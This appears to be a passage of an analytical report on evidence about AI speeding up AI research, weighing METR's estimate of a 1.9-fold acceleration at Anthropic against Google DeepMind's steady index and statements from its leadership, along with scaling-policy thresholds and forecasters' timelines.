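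It is also unclear whether the acceleration would then sustain itself without more people or chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that this requires AI both to take over new research tasks quickly and to get cheaper quickly at the ones it already does. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the paper's simulations. But the simulations left out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, so 49% is probably too high if Epoch AI is right about bottlenecks.

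In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the feedback is strong enough only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift after the company's models had gained 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the figure is rising. Google's flagship models gained 11 points between June 2025 and February 2026. If the whole illustrative uplift of 1.29 had come in those eight months, it would be about 2% a point.

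## Evidence that points the other way: Anthropic's speed-up and DeepMind's later statement

Anthropic appears to be improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion in the assessment it published on 5 November 2026, about three weeks after Google DeepMind released the Argon report. Faster coding alone could hardly produce a gain that large.

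### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so it presumably had to take many of the company's measurements as given.

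The main public evidence of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Accounts of the baseline differ. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, compare the current pace with that of a year earlier, and Cotra compares it with the previous twelve months. But Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both give a baseline of 19 months. Almost all of that period falls after April 2024, when, according to Ho and colleagues, progress across the industry sped up, so METR's doubling doesn't come from comparing Anthropic's current pace with the slower years before then. METR does say that the historical rate may still have been unusually slow,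 which would make its estimate too high.

People cite several ranges, which measure different kinds of uncertainty. The table also shows how many extra points each speed-up would add to Google's index in a year, given its usual rate of 0.1 points a month.

| Speed-up | What it describes | Extra points on Google's index after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.1 |
| 1.5–2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around that estimate | 0.6–2.2 |
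| 1.1–2.9 | Results from other ways of analysing the scores | 0.1–2.3 |
| 1.4 | The result with models from all developers included | 0.5 |
| 1.3–3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given everything it saw | 0.4–2.4 |

The confidence interval assumes that METR analysed the scores in the right way. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and at the low end there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

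METR suggests two ways to interpret the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing it with them could understate its progress. The choice matters because a 40% speed-up has many more ordinary explanations than a 90% one.

### How much of it is due to AI

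METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else about 0.2. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year.

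The estimate is hard to check. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had cited no decisive evidence for the cause, and Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out the explanation Google gave for Argon's high score, but not other causes, such as more staff or better management.

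METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that made them expect such contributions soon. Google also found that humans were still involved in its research, so the two labs may differ more in how fast they are moving than in how much work they have automated. At Anthropic, AI apparently speeds people up a great deal without replacing them.

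### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would be especially useful for comparing Anthropic with Google. If, for example, the unredacted estimates showed that algorithmic progress had sped up by a factor of 2.5 while final scores rose twice as fast, outsiders could check whether the two figures were consistent.

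Readers therefore have to place an unusual amount of trust in METR's judgement. There are some good reasons to do so. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the models for free, and it said publicly how much the company had withheld. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter.

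The published evidence also mostly concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. METR is unsure how closely these scores track wider abilities. This seriously limits what the doubling means for the world, but it doesn't explain why Google found none, because Google's index also consists of benchmark scores.

### Why Google's index shows nothing similar

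A speed-up of 90% since October 2025 would have been easy to see at Google. Google's index could have failed to detect Anthropic's acceleration only if the true figure was near the bottom of METR's ranges. If it was 1.3, for instance, the extra 0.4 points would be close to Argon's lead.

The time windows don't explain much either. Google's series runs from late 2024 to October 2026, so it covers about a year on each side of Anthropic's speed-up. A more important difference is that METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models, which show the results of research sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's own estimate had been about 1.7 before the newest internal models raised it to about 1.9. A speed-up of 1.7 would still have added about 0.8 points to Google's index in a year.

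A large part of Anthropic's gain may have come in one jump with Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than its predecessors. The title of the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the jump. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would make about 23 months of progress in a year. If eight of those came within two months, the other ten months would have produced about 15 months of progress, or 1.5 times the old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and got a similar result, finding that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the scores well.

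Progress could later fall back towards its old pace if the jump came from extra compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos used more compute than the trend would predict, citing leaked information that placed it in a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. But METR saw the actual compute data and rejected faster compute growth as the cause, and its conclusion should count for more than leaks. *Over Eight Months* also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models for its internal benchmarks, the opposite of one of METR's readings. Outsiders can't tell which is right, but even if only a 1.5-fold speed-up remained, it would be large enough for Google to notice.

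Google's scores also jumped with Argon, but nobody has yet published enough later scores to show whether Google's slope changed too. Anthropic's series includes several models after Mythos, some unreleased, and dprkay agrees that their scores rule out a jump with no change in slope.

Slower growth in compute could have hidden a speed-up at Google, but probably not one as large as Anthropic's. If algorithms supply half of all progress, AI must have made them improve about 2.4 times as fast to account for its share of Anthropic's gain. With the same help, Google's overall progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before even if its training compute had stopped growing, which is hard to believe at a company whose parent planned to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026. If compute had contributed half as much as usual, progress would have been almost 1.5 times as fast.

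### Who did the measuring

An outside group assessed Anthropic, while Google assessed itself. A company has some reason to report a speed-up below its own threshold, since crossing the threshold brings new duties. Anthropic's earlier reports show how this can affect the wording. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

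The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two phrases describe nearly the same number with different emphasis. A similar difference in emphasis could lead Google to describe a 20% speed-up as "no significant" acceleration, but not to describe a doubling as a straight line.

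Google could publish each model's score on each benchmark. Outsiders could then fit their own index and check whether old and new benchmarks both show a steady trend, without learning anything about how Google trains its models.

### Better tools, or earlier use of them

The most likely explanation is that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers more, or had been helping them for longer. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models let them do about twelve times as much work. METR's work on surveys suggests these self-reports could be far too high. But even half that increase, about six times as much work, would fall within the range of four to nine times that Cotra calculated for a doubling of overall progress.

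Google began using AI heavily late in the period its index covers. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the Argon report showing that changes with around 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% of all code changes in April 2026 to 91% in September. If research takes half a year or more to affect a released model, most of the models in Google's series came too early to show the effect. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, so Google may be several months behind.

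Google's agents still seem to need a lot of help with real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data from inside Google and OpenAI. A reconstruction of METR's trend from benchmark scores predicted that in September AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam puts this length at 177 times Google's internal figure and 133 times OpenAI's, which implies tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI.

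An 80% success rate is a demanding standard for messy work. If one task in five is impossible because someone forgot to grant access to a file, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%. So the measured task length could be very short even at a company whose agents were quite useful. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so it's unclear whether its agents are better at this kind of work or just have better benchmark scores. Naam criticises Anthropic for asking the public to accept such an important finding without such data.

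Some Google employees reportedly doubted how good Argon was at coding, though Google denied this. Even if they were right, Argon's coding ability wouldn't explain the steady trend, because Argon arrived too late to have helped much with the models in the series. It would matter more for whether Google's research speeds up over the following months.

### When a doubling crosses a threshold

Anthropic's threshold is more precise than Google's. Cotra describes the version in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of Google's framework, which took effect in July 2026. It has two parts:

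- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Google's threshold requires only a "substantial" acceleration, without a number or a baseline period, so a 1.6-fold speed-up might meet it but would fall short of the doubling in Anthropic's rule. Anthropic's rule can apply earlier, however, because an expected doubling counts, whereas Google's describes an acceleration that AI has already produced.

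By Anthropic's standard, Google would need to gain about 0.2 points a month instead of 0.1, and its series has no sustained period close to that rate. Anthropic's progress would very likely meet Google's definition, since a 90% increase would normally be called substantial.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has met its own definition. METR's main estimate is slightly below two, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. The baselines may also differ. If Anthropic progressed especially fast for part of METR's baseline period, before AI contributed much, the "fastest sustained rate" would be higher than the average and the threshold harder to reach. If AI was already helping noticeably by the summer of 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that help, and a comparison with an earlier period could show a larger speed-up.

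In early November Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the earlier models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

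The statement to investors adds little independent evidence. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a possible risk before it is certain, and some investors would see faster research as good news. Still, Anthropic would have had trouble writing the sentence if it had thought its research was speeding up by only 10 or 20%.

### Kavukcuoglu's interview

On 29 November 2026 the Financial Times published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August, credited self-improvement for the lab's recent gains and faster releases. The News International paraphrased him as considering recursive self-improvement a major factor. Taken with the rest of what he said, this contrasts less with the October finding than it seems to.

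An Arabic translation of the interview, موريس (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, also includes a more ordinary explanation. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had not become good overnight. It had decided six or seven months earlier which investments it needed, and those investments had gradually begun to produce results. He also pointed to the advantage of designing chips, data centres, models and products within one company. These remarks agree well with the October report's explanation of Argon's score.

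AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Suppose a lab's researchers used to raise its index by ten points a year, but the easy ideas have run out and they would now add only seven on their own. If AI adds the other three, it accounts for 30% of the lab's progress. The models still improve at the old rate, though, and the October finding was about that rate.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster pace of releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 28 October, and Hydrogen and Neon in mid-November, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026). Earlier in the year, Google had taken 106 days to release four Flash models, so the pace roughly doubled. But the four new models are versions of Gemini 4 that balance speed and depth differently. They probably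 share much of their research and training, and releasing four versions of one model takes far less research than developing four separate models.

Three of the four came after the Argon report, so Kavukcuoglu may partly have been describing later progress. The six or seven months he mentioned began in April or May, when AI's involvement in Google's code was about to rise steeply, so the November models may be the first to benefit much from it. But Argon was one of the recent models too, and the two accounts differ on it because the October report did not credit AI for Argon's score.

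Google's research had also been recovering from a bad year. Several well-known researchers left when the leadership changed in August, and the new models then improved morale, according to Morris. If low morale had been slowing the lab down, a recovery could have sped up progress in the autumn without any help from AI.

Ten days before the interview, Kavukcuoglu said on Google DeepMind's own podcast that AI agents already controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents also decide which experiments to run. This goes further than writing code, because agents now make some of the choices that had remained with researchers. But Kavukcuoglu also said that the lab was still far from a full cycle in which AI develops one generation after another without people. Radar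 Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) notes that Google gave no figure for the agents' share of the compute or their contribution to recent gains.

Both statements came from people with something at stake. A finding of acceleration in the October report could have led to new safeguards and approvals. Kavukcuoglu spoke in November, a month after Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day over its AI spending, and he had good reason to show that the spending was producing results. The October report is stronger evidence about the period it covers, because its scores would have been different if research had doubled in speed. Kavukcuoglu's statement is some evidence that research accelerated later, but it doesn't show by how much.

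Neon's score on Google's index could help settle this. A model on the old trend would score about 3.1 in mid-November. Neon is a mid-range model, so a score at or above Argon's 3.3 would suggest that Argon's lead came from more than its size. Google would still have to show how much compute Neon used before anyone could attribute the difference to AI.

### What forecasters made of the evidence

Many forecasters had expected much less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Forecasters who shared that view should change it considerably if METR's estimate of 1.9 is right. But METR's alternative analyses go as low as 1.1, so how much they should change it depends partly on how far they trust the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

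The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. All of the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. The group now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

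The date when such AI first exists depends on the fastest developer, so Google's steady trend is only weak evidence against an early date.

Cotra argues that naively extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. That would happen only if better models kept making researchers faster, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the detail about bottlenecks, so the public has little basis for judging whether the extrapolation is reasonable.

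Naam thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a stronger objection to full automation in 2027 than to METR's estimate, because an agent that needs correcting every ten minutes can help researchers a great deal but can't take over their jobs.

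Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, also expected full automation to take much longer, giving a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gave a similar outcome roughly two to three times that chance, and for a date one year earlier. The two forecasts are therefore closer on the next two years than the dates 2027 and 2040 might suggest. Much of the disagreement is about how long automation will take if no explosion comes first.
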